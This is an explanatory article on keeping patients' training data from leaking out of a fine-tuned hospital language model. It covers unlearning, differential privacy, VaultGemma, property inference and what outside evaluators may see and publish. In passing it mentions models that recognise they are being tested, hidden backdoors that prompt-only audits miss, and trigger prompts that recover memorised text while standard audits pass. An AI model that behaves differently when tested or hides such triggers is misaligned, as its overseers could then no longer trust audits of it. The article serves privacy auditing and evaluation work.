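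The evidence from a real language model is weaker. On Pythia-70M, four unlearning methods left the probe's score at 86% to 93%. The set of texts was so small that shuffled labels gave a best score of 93% or more in about one test in twenty. A version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which has memorised nothing, produced more than half of the signal that Rupa and Andy attribute to memorisation. A probe that recognises a memorised passage also does not recover its words. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe relied on, the model still recited the text almost as well as before, so the probe and the recitation seem to depend on different parts of the activations.

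### Building inspection into the test

The gap between suppression and removal is a reason to inspect the edited model before releasing it, and a developer can do so with the same methods that revealed the gap. For further training, the hospital needs a control, because a model may also learn to guess the missing details from the new text. The control is a model that never trained on the planted records. If a is the share of planted codes a model gives correctly, the quantity to measure is

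retained = a(edited model after extra training) − a(control after the same training)

The extra text should be letters about other patients, in the same format but without the codes. A clearly positive result means the edit left something behind.

A result near zero is less conclusive. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned networks to stop using certain grammatical rules, then measured how many training steps they needed to relearn them. The networks relearned most of the rules faster than a new network could learn them, as long as the fine-tuning had not gone on too long. But the simplest rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning can therefore result from strong suppression, so the hospital should try several lengths of extra training.

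Probes have a trap of their own. After Rupa and Andy applied their own removal method to Pythia-70M, a new probe on the last layer got every answer wrong. An auditor who saw 0% accuracy might conclude that the information was gone, but an attacker would only need to reverse the answers to get 100%. They therefore report

max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

and compare it with the same figure for shuffled labels. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues score membership tests in a similar way, since a model that has learned to avoid its training records can give them away by finding them unusually improbable.

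Even a careful developer may be unable to remove memorised data without hurting the model's performance. AlphaGalileo's *New Approach Finds Privacy Vulnerability and Performance Are Intertwined* describes a study by Fang and Kim, which found that only a few weights account for much of a model's exposure to membership inference, and that those weights are also among the most important for its performance. Fang and Kim adjusted these weights and then fine-tuned the model. This balanced privacy and performance better than four earlier defences, but they say it is extremely difficult to reduce the risk without hurting performance.

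For letters in its own fine-tuning set, it is simpler for the hospital to delete the ones that leaked and fine-tune the base model again. The new weights can't contain details from the deleted letters unless those details also appear in other letters or in the base model. Ruzzetti and colleagues rule out retraining because of its cost, which is a good reason for a model trained on trillions of words, but an adapter trained on 50,000 letters is much cheaper to retrain. Editing is more useful for personal data that was already in the base model, which the hospital can't retrain.

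Either way, the hospital should finish removing memorised data before it publishes any version of the model. If it releases a model, discovers a leak and then releases an edited version, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. With PME the difference is Δ, which the method builds from the keys of the deleted records. Someone with a copy of a letter could compute its key, check whether it fits Δ, and learn whether the hospital wanted that letter removed.

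## Limits set during training

Editing and steering deal only with leaks somebody has already found. Before training starts, the hospital can also set a limit on how much any one letter can change the model. If the limit is strict enough, it holds no matter which tools an analyst later uses on the weights.

### Differential privacy

Training involves chance, for instance in which letters the program picks for each step, so the same letters can produce many different models. Call the training procedure M, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. In the standard definition, which Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, restate, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

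Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair and every set S of possible models. When ε is small, the published model is almost as likely to have come from training without Neil's letter as from training with it.

The term δ allows for rare exceptions and must be very small. A procedure that published each letter in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 50,000 letters and δ = 1/100,000, it would publish one letter every two runs on average. The usual training methods do not fail this way, but the hospital should still choose a δ far below one in 50,000.

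The usual method, DP-SGD, replaces the gradient in each training step with

g̃ = (1/B) Σ cᵢgᵢ + (σ/B) z

Here B is the number of letters in the batch and gᵢ is the gradient for letter i. The factor cᵢ clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit, here 1, to that limit. The program then adds random noise z, drawn separately for each weight, with its strength set by σ. Without clipping, a very unusual letter could change the weights so much that no reasonable amount of noise would hide its effect. Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, and a program called a privacy accountant computes the total ε from the dataset size, the batch size, the number of steps and the noise.

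### Why later analysis cannot weaken the guarantee

Let A be any analysis of the weights θ, such as a probe, an activation oracle or a method from 2040, and let T be any set of conclusions it might reach. Collect all the models that would lead A to a conclusion in T:

S = {θ : A(θ) ∈ T}

The definition already covers this S, so

Pr[A(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = exp(ε) · Pr[A(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

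The limit on the weights therefore also applies to the conclusions, a result called the post-processing property. If A makes random choices, the inequality holds for each possible set of choices and so also on average. The proof doesn't depend on how A works or how much computing power it uses, and it holds even if the analyst knows every other letter in the dataset.

The guarantee holds only if the analyst learns about the letter solely through the trained model. Like the data-processing limit, it doesn't cover recordings of the model's activations on the real letters. Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee. If the hospital trains two models on the same letters, each with ε = 2, the guarantee against someone who has both is only ε = 4.

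### What ε means for one patient

Suppose an insurer thinks there is an even chance that the hospital trained on Neil's letter. Bayes' rule multiplies the insurer's prior odds by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the evidence if the letter was in the data, and that of the same evidence if it was not. Ignoring δ, this ratio cannot exceed exp(ε). Starting from even odds, the insurer's confidence therefore cannot rise above

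exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε))

| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These upper bounds hold for every possible attack, and real attacks usually fall well below them. But at ε = 5 or 8 the bound is so high that the guarantee alone gives a patient little protection.

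Che (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, proves a matching limit on memorisation scores that compare models trained with and without a record. These scores cannot exceed tanh(ε/2). At ε = 2, the limit is 0.76, which is the difference between 88% and 12%.

The definition also limits how often an attacker can guess a secret correctly. If an attacker using a model trained without Neil's letter would name his diagnosis correctly 5% of the time, then at ε = 2 the published model can raise this to at most 37%. For an eight-digit hospital number that the attacker could otherwise only guess at random, the limit is about seven in 100 million. Che finds that differential privacy controls extraction only if the secret is hard enough to guess beforehand, with a threshold beyond which the control fails, so it protects random identifiers much better than common diagnoses.

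### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. They trained it on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for the largest Gemma 2 model, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step adds noise to an average over the batch, so larger batches make the noise less harmful. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips.

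The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a whole document. A sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. In announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence. A guarantee with an 88% ceiling cannot support that claim alone, but a test is consistent with it. The team prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model did so for some passages.

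VaultGemma is much less capable than comparable models. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B and 6% for the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, it scored 39%, compared with 61% for Gemma 3 1B and 48% for GPT-2. Google puts the gap at about five years of progress, though VaultGemma scored below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Privacy may not explain the whole difference from Gemma 3, which also has a newer training recipe.

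The low score on factual questions follows from how the protection works, because a training method that hides what only one record contains also hides useful facts found in only one record. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times during the run. Their dataset was small, and private training works better with more data, so training on a larger dataset might give better results.

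Private models also tend to fill such gaps with errors. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Noise spreads the model's probability over more candidate words, which seems to make wrong words more likely. A hospital that trains a model this way to protect its patients' letters could therefore get a model that writes the wrong dose more often.

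No one seems to have openly released a larger privately pretrained model since VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights, but mentions no private pretraining other than VaultGemma's. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale.

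### Private fine-tuning

The hospital starts from a public model, so it can apply differential privacy to the fine-tuning alone. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this on four models with 1 to 2 billion weights each. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training data, each between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text before each one. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the addresses and numbers that had appeared five times and 95% of those that had appeared twenty times.

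Clipping without noise did not reliably reduce extraction. In Llama, it lowered the extraction rate for details that had appeared twenty times to 39%, but the model still completed every detail that had appeared fifty times. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the rate for details that had appeared fifty times from 62% to 83%. With both clipping and noise, at ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts succeeded, and sampling ten random answers for each detail also recovered nothing.

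The theory does not fully explain this result. The table above gives a ceiling of 99.3% at ε = 5 for a record that appears once. A detail that appears fifty times counts as fifty records, for which the guarantee offers almost no protection. The zero is therefore an experimental result that applies only to prompting. Noor and colleagues did not try attacks that use the weights or activations, and one of those might find something.

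The protection lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in which guessing gives 33%. Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with noise, Gemma 2 2B's fell from 86% to 74%, and VaultGemma's fell to chance.

A privacy guarantee covers only the data used in the training stage it was applied to. VaultGemma was pretrained privately, but after ordinary fine-tuning it repeated 46% of the details that had appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data. Private fine-tuning protects the hospital's letters, but not personal data that the base model had already memorised.

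A patient may also have many letters. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting people instead of sequences when each piece of data clearly belongs to one person, as a hospital letter does. The hospital would then treat all of Neil's letters as one record and clip their combined gradient. This lowers accuracy further, because the noise has to hide all the information about him in the letters.

### Facts that many records share

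If a fact appears in k records, removing it means changing k records. One change can multiply a probability by at most exp(ε), so k changes can multiply it by at most

exp(ε) × exp(ε) × … = exp(kε)

At ε = 2, having three letters instead of one raises the ceiling on an insurer's confidence from 88% to 99.8%. Che shows that the rule behind the higher figure is too pessimistic for exact copies and derives the true limit, but that limit also weakens as the number of copies grows.

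For the make-up of the dataset, k is very large. Raising the share of HIV patients from 5% to 20% changes 7,500 of the 50,000 letters, and a bound of exp(15,000) is too loose to limit anything. Even strict differential privacy therefore leaves the hospital's mix of patients readable. Differential privacy is designed this way, because a model that revealed nothing its training examples have in common would have learned nothing. *Lessons Learned* reviews experiments in which differential privacy made property inference only slightly less successful.

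That paper, from 2022, was the first to focus on defences against property inference. In its main proposal, property unlearning, a model's owner trains a meta-classifier, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the model's weights until the meta-classifier gives both candidate properties a probability of 50%. This worked against that meta-classifier on all three test datasets and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

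It did not fool other meta-classifiers. The team repeated the procedure against 15 meta-classifiers in turn on each of 200 models, then tested the models with five new ones. Some of these still identified the property in most or all of the models. Others confidently gave the opposite answer, which also reveals the property.

LIME, an interpretability tool that estimates which inputs a classifier relies on, helped explain the failure. Here the inputs were a model's weights. Two meta-classifiers trained the same way relied on clearly different weights in the same model. The property had left traces in many places, so hiding it from one meta-classifier still left many traces that another could use.

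Changing the data before training did better. Adding random noise to face photos reduced the accuracy of an attack that inferred their ethnic make-up from 86.5% to 52%, close to guessing, but lowered the model's accuracy at its own task by 13 points. A different kind of noise gave almost the same protection and lowered the model's accuracy by only 4.4 points. The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the noise, and one who added the same noise to the shadow models' training data would probably do better.

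The more recent defence by Huang and colleagues has a similar weakness. It retrains a finished language model so that its output suggests a false ratio. In one version, the model writes a batch of dialogues, a classifier counts those with female patients, and training rewards dialogues with patients of whichever sex is below the target share. The team considers it generally infeasible to make every possible attack produce the same false answer.

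Resampling avoids this problem by changing the share that the weights could reveal. If the hospital always trains on a set in which 1% of letters concern HIV, whatever the true share among its patients, an analyst who recovers the training share exactly learns only the 1% figure. Other features of the letters, such as which clinics wrote them, may still reveal something about the true share. The hospital also has to know in advance which shares are sensitive. It should reach the target by dropping letters, since repeating some of them would make those patients' details easier to extract.

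### Simpler measures

Most developers do not use differential privacy, and those who do must still decide what to include in the training data. Four other measures are less demanding, and each reduces a different kind of leak.

| Measure | Leak it mainly reduces | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving sensitive data out | Every kind, for the data left out | Whatever the remaining text implies |
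| Removing duplicates | Extraction of repeated records | Membership, and facts repeated in different words |
| Mixing in unrelated data | The topic of the fine-tuning set | Individual records, and the topic under stronger methods |
| Keeping rare strings out of the tokenizer | The presence of those strings, visible in the vocabulary | Anything stored in the weights |

Leaving data out is the most reliable limit, because no analysis can recover a letter that never influenced the weights. Google filtered some personal information out of VaultGemma's data even though it also used differential privacy. However, it is hard to find everything that could reveal a secret. In a test with census records, *Lessons Learned* removed the sex column. A meta-classifier still correctly identified which of two sex ratios the data had in 63.5% of cases, down from 91.5%, because columns such as occupation carry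 some of the same information. Similarly, deleting the word "HIV" from a letter would leave the names of drugs that could reveal the diagnosis.

Removing duplicates works well against extraction. When Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details with different numbers of repetitions, the model reproduced none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. But deleting identical letters does not remove a hospital number that occurs in ten different letters, so the hospital should also remove or replace such identifiers within each letter. Fewer repetitions also make differential privacy more useful, since they reduce k.

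Mixing web text into the training data hid the topic of the cake documents from one interpretability method but not from another. It does not give a single patient similar protection, because the patient's letter still produces its own gradient, which the web text does not remove.

The tokenizer needs separate attention because anyone can read its vocabulary, such as the gambling phrases in gpt-oss's, without analysing the weights. Differentially private training doesn't cover the tokenizer, and VaultGemma uses the same non-private one as earlier Gemma models. If the hospital built its own tokenizer from the letters, a consultant's full name could become a token. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the base model's tokenizer. Gemma's tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits, so no phone number can become a token.

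### Checking a developer's claim

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so someone who receives only the finished model normally has to trust the developer that it was used. In *Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning Models' Weights?*, Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023) trained 160,000 small image classifiers, half of them with DP-SGD. They found that a meta-classifier could tell the two groups apart from their weights, even on datasets and network designs it had not seen. Their method applies property inference, an attack technique, to checking for a privacy protection.

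The test detects the traces of clipping and noise, but it does not measure ε or show whether the developer counted a patient's letters as one record or as thirty. No one has shown that it works on large language models. Testing a model for leaks can't verify a stated ε either. Che describes billion-parameter models from which one prompt with a reserved trigger recovers a text word for word, while the audits that developers commonly use find nothing wrong. To verify ε, an outsider would need the training code and a record of the dataset size, batch size, number of steps and noise level used to calculate it.

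## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator looking for hidden faults in the hospital's model usually needs the weights and activations, and sometimes the letters themselves. With that access, the evaluator could also read private letters, or recover parts of them with the same tools that reveal the faults. The hospital therefore has to decide what an evaluator may see and tell others before bringing one in.

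### The case for access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need to inspect models' internals. At the time, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on prompting and limited documentation. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they can easily miss a backdoor or another rare failure. Gradients let them search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and interpretability can give stronger evidence of what the model knows.

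Two of their arguments apply to leaks of training data. The first is that prompting doesn't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately. If the hospital adds a filter that deletes phone numbers from its chatbot's answers, the chatbot may pass every test while the model behind it still recites the numbers. The second is that a developer who knows the test prompts can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. This can also happen without any intent to deceive. GRACE stopped most leaks only for the exact prompts it had stored.

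Access to the weights doesn't include access to the training data. Casper and colleagues put the data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A privacy audit often needs the training data. An evaluator who gets 200 email addresses out of the hospital's model can't tell which are real without the letters or a list made from them. The most informative privacy audit therefore requires the material the hospital wants to protect.

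Evaluators have since also asked for access during training. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is too late to catch faults that arise earlier in development or while the company uses the model internally. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. But each checkpoint an evaluator examines is another version of the model that could leak training data. For example, a letter that the model memorised early in training and later largely forgot may still be recoverable from an early checkpoint.

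Some people dispute that auditors need access to a model's internals. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. "Always" is certainly too strong, but prompting is enough for many questions, and every audit needs it because it shows what users will actually get. For example, an auditor can prompt the chatbot to test whether it gives out patients' addresses, and a second auditor can repeat the test without seeing anything confidential.

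A sensible minimum is to give the evaluator as much access as the model's eventual users will have. If the hospital only hosts a chatbot, prompting covers most of what an outsider could try. But if it plans to publish the weights, an evaluator who is only allowed to send prompts can't test what anyone will be able to do with the downloaded weights.

### Four ways to give access

The table lists four arrangements, starting with the one that exposes the most.

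| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What leaves the hospital | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over the weights | The whole model | A complete copy | Anything that present or future tools can recover |
| Work on site | The model, and often the letters, on the hospital's computers | An approved report, and what people remember | Details in the report or in conversation |
| Remote queries | Only the results that an interface returns | Every result | Facts that several results reveal together |
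| Confidential hardware | Only the output of an approved program | That output | Facts in the output, or secrets exposed by a flaw in the program or the chip |

Handing over the weights gives the evaluator the most freedom, but patients' privacy then depends on the evaluator's security. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. METR also limits what its own staff can see. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the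 researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Such rules reduce the risk of a leak, but the hospital cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights.

For on-site work, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests sharing some information with only part of the auditing team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Companies planning a merger use similar arrangements, in which a "clean team" works in a controlled "clean room". At the hospital, two of the evaluator's six staff might compare the model's output with the letters and tell the other four that 31 of 200 addresses were real, without saying which. The four would have to trust that count. The agreement gives the two a strong reason not to disclose what they read, but they may still remember it.

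Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. No person would then need to read the letters. But a summary can quote a letter, and an evaluator who chooses the instructions could ask for a quotation. Somebody at the hospital would therefore have to check the summaries as carefully as they would check a person's notes.

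On-site work has a drawback for the evaluator too, because the hospital supplies the computers and could show the evaluator a different model from the one it releases. If the hospital publishes the weights, the evaluator can check for this by computing a hash of the weights file during the audit and comparing it with the hash of the published file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any weight changes.

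With remote queries, the evaluator sends requests or code, the hospital's computers run them, and an interface returns the results. Casper and colleagues describe a permissive version, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. One way to prevent copying is to cap the size of the results. At one megabyte a day, copying the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 44 years. But the same cap may do almost nothing to protect patients, because a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis fit in about 200 bytes, so one day's results could hold these details for 5,000 patients.

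The interface therefore also has to restrict what kinds of result it returns. It might refuse to show the activations for a single letter and return only averages over many. Even this fails if the evaluator can choose the letters. Let āₙ be the average over n letters that include Neil's, and āₙ₋₁ the average over the same letters without his. Then

n āₙ − (n − 1) āₙ₋₁ = the activations for Neil's letter

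and a probe might read his diagnosis from them. To prevent this, the interface would have to reject requests that differ too little from earlier ones, or add noise to each answer.

Confidential hardware can enforce an agreed rule without relying on the staff of either side. The processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read them, and it signs a hash of the program it is running. The hospital releases the key to its weights only if the hash matches a program that both sides have approved. The evaluator can keep test prompts secret from the hospital in the same way. Someone with physical access to the machine may still defeat the encryption or infer secrets from timing and power use. More importantly, the hardware doesn't check whether the output reveals patient data, so it would run an approved program that prints the model's most confident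 guess at each patient's diagnosis.

### How much a report can reveal

Whatever the evaluator sees, the public learns only what leaves. Suppose a report R consists of m answers, each yes or no, to questions that the evaluator fixed before seeing any private data. There are 2ᵐ possible reports. The entropy H(R) is the average number of bits needed to specify which report appeared, and it is largest when all of them are equally likely. The information that the report carries about the letters D is therefore at most

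I(D;R) = H(R) − H(R|D) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ 2ᵐ = m bits

The data-processing limit holds only if the analyst has no access to the letters except through the weights. The limit here depends only on the size of the report, so it holds even if the evaluator has read every letter. It also holds however much background knowledge the reader has.

The limit also restricts guessing. Suppose an attacker tries to name a secret, such as Neil's hospital number. For each possible report, the probability that this report appears and the attacker then guesses correctly is no larger than the attacker's best chance without a report. Adding up over all 2ᵐ reports gives

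chance with the report ≤ 2ᵐ × chance without it

If the hospital number has eight random digits, ten yes-or-no answers can raise the chance of guessing it from one in 100 million to at most about one in 98,000. A diagnosis is much easier to work out. If twenty diagnoses are plausible, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify the right one, since five answers can distinguish up to 2⁵ = 32 possibilities.

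The questions have to be fixed in advance because a question can itself leak information. If the evaluator reads the letters and then reports "Can the chatbot disclose that Neil has HIV? No", the question reveals his diagnosis to everyone who reads the report. Free text can leak much more. A ten-page report of 30,000 characters has room for ten complete letters, so the limit is nearly useless for ordinary prose, though it is useful for a form with a few boxes to tick.

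Even a single bit of leaked information can do serious harm. Suppose the hospital trained one model only on letters from its HIV clinic. Neil suspects that it used his letter without permission and asks the evaluator to check. His insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that he was in the data. If the insurer saw the answer, it would gain only 0.29 bits on average, because the answer is probably no. But a yes would raise its estimate from 5% to 100%, so the average understates how much a yes would reveal about Neil. The evaluator should therefore give the answer to Neil alone.

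The information in repeated reports adds up. If each of k reports has m yes-or-no answers, together they can carry up to km bits. Suppose evaluators ask whether at least 25,000 of the hospital's 50,000 letters concern HIV, and then keep halving the remaining range. Sixteen answers reveal the exact number. Exact numbers become dangerous when the data changes. Suppose a spring report gives 100 letters about HIV. Neil then withdraws his letter, the hospital retrains the model, and an autumn report gives 99. Neither number identifies anyone, but a reader who knows that Neil's was the only letter withdrawn learns his diagnosis. If two organisations wrote the reports, neither might notice that together they reveal it. The hospital is better placed to keep a record of all the information that has left through its evaluators.

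Adding random errors to the answers can weaken these inferences. If an evaluator reports the truth three times in four and the opposite otherwise, a yes only triples the insurer's odds, raising an estimate of 5% to about 14%. This method works well for estimating a total from many answers, because the errors average out, but badly for a safety report whose reader needs to know whether the model has one particular backdoor.

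### Publishing what a feature responds to

Interpretability reports often contain many short quotations. To show what a feature from a sparse autoencoder stands for, researchers run the model on a collection of text C, measure how strongly the feature responds to each passage, and print the passages with the strongest responses:

xⱼ = the passage x in C with the largest aⱼ(x)

Here aⱼ(x) is the activation of feature j on passage x. Readers can then judge whether a label such as "kidney disease" fits. If C consists of the hospital's letters, the report prints private text, much as an explanation that returns training records does.

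The patients quoted will often be the ones most at risk of being identified. If a feature responds to a rare disease, its top passages come from the letters of the few people who have it. Blacking out their names may not be enough, because a neighbour could recognise the unusual case described in the rest of the passage.

The quotations can also add up to a lot of text. PrivacyScalpel used an autoencoder with 65,536 features. If the hospital used one that size and published ten 100-character passages for each feature, it would publish 65.5 million characters, compared with 150 million in all its letters. Many passages would overlap, but a complete set of feature pages could still expose a substantial part of the data.

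The simplest safeguard is to choose the passages from public text. If nobody used the letters to choose C, the printed passages depend on the letters only through the weights, so the data-processing limit applies again:

I(D;R|C) ≤ I(D;θ|C)

Sentences from private letters then appear only if they were already public. The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining show that ordinary web text is enough for some kinds of analysis, since both compare models without using the fine-tuning data. They also show that this safeguard can't hide the subject of that data. If the features that fine-tuning strengthened all respond to public web pages about HIV drugs, readers will learn what the letters were about.

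Public text also makes some features harder to interpret. A feature that responds to an abbreviation used only at this hospital may have no good match on the web, so the evaluator could mislabel it or dismiss it as noise. The evaluator could instead write imitation letters, or generate them with a language model that has never seen the real ones. The hospital's own model is a poor choice for this because it may repeat its training data.

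Feature labels need the same care as passages, because even a short label can name a person. For example, someone who has read the private passages might label a feature "letters signed by Dr. Rodriguez". It is safer to write the label from public text, test it on the real letters inside the hospital, and publish only how often it predicted the feature's response. If that result is given as a whole-number percentage, it reveals less than seven bits of information about the letters.

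### Current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading developers brought outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". The evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

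"Training information" could mean the settings of a training run, the sources of the data or the data itself. Anthropic gives a commercial reason for keeping it confidential, but a rule designed to protect trade secrets does not necessarily protect the people in the data. A competitor might want to know how many medical records a training set contains, but publishing a single patient's record could greatly harm that patient even though the record would have no commercial value.

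METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, shows how much such rules can remove. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. A developer would probably raise the same objection to a report on what a model's internals reveal about its training data, since the choice of data is one of the things competitors most want to know.

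OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI lists "training and evaluation data" among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI says it will give them relevant training data and selected checkpoints.

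Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a narrower pilot. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks, on devices OpenAI provides. They may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They may also read selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transcripts from reinforcement learning are training data, because the model learns from its own scored attempts. If OpenAI built any of the tasks from users' conversations, the transcripts could contain those users' words.

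Goodfire's work is closest to the concern here, because it will send interpretability researchers to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A report that stays inside the company is safer for privacy, since the company already has the data, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging the model. When Goodfire does publish, its choice of example text will matter for privacy.

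Critics have mostly complained that OpenAI's assessors see too little. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the access OpenAI had promised. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask OpenAI for more, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That record will help readers distinguish faults Transluce looked for and didn't find from those it had no means of finding.

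### How redaction can hide a fault

If an evaluator gets 31 real addresses out of the hospital's model, the public report clearly shouldn't print them, because removing them protects patients. But the hospital might also want to delete the number 31, or the fact that the evaluator used a blank letter as a prompt. All three are non-public information, but removing the number mainly protects the hospital.

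OpenAI's contract with Transluce lets it request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful, but readers can't check whether OpenAI follows it, and a developer can usually find a confidentiality reason for removing something embarrassing. Apollo also may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, so its public report would omit a leak that it found only in such a model.

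A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate slightly under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. The public version fairly summarized the best estimate but left out this uncertainty. A hospital could do the same by writing that its model "does not reveal patient records" when the evaluator had found no records in 5,000 prompts but had not tried steering. METR could notice Anthropic's omission only because it had seen both versions.

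Someone outside the developer's management therefore needs the full text. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Brundage and colleagues recommend full reports for boards and company executives, and in some cases for regulators. For a privacy fault, a regulator is a better choice than a board, which has some interest in keeping the fault quiet. The full report should still leave out the patients' names if the regulator doesn't need them.

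It also helps that all three evaluators whose terms are public (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) may say when redactions have affected their conclusions. But METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered, and readers who are told that evidence is missing still can't weigh it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while the public has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgment. Keeping a test secret also prevents other researchers from finding its mistakes.

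Canaries can avoid part of this problem. If the hospital plants them in a test copy of its model, the evaluator can publish everything about these made-up patients, including the prompts, the model's exact answers and the features that activated. Other researchers can then check the method in full. For the real letters, the report needs only a few numbers. Before the audit, the hospital and the evaluator could agree on a short list of items that the hospital may not redact, such as how many real records the evaluator recovered, what access the evaluator had, and whether the hospital has fixed the fault. Because the list is short and agreed before anyone sees the results, the limit of m bits applies to it, with each number counted at its full length.

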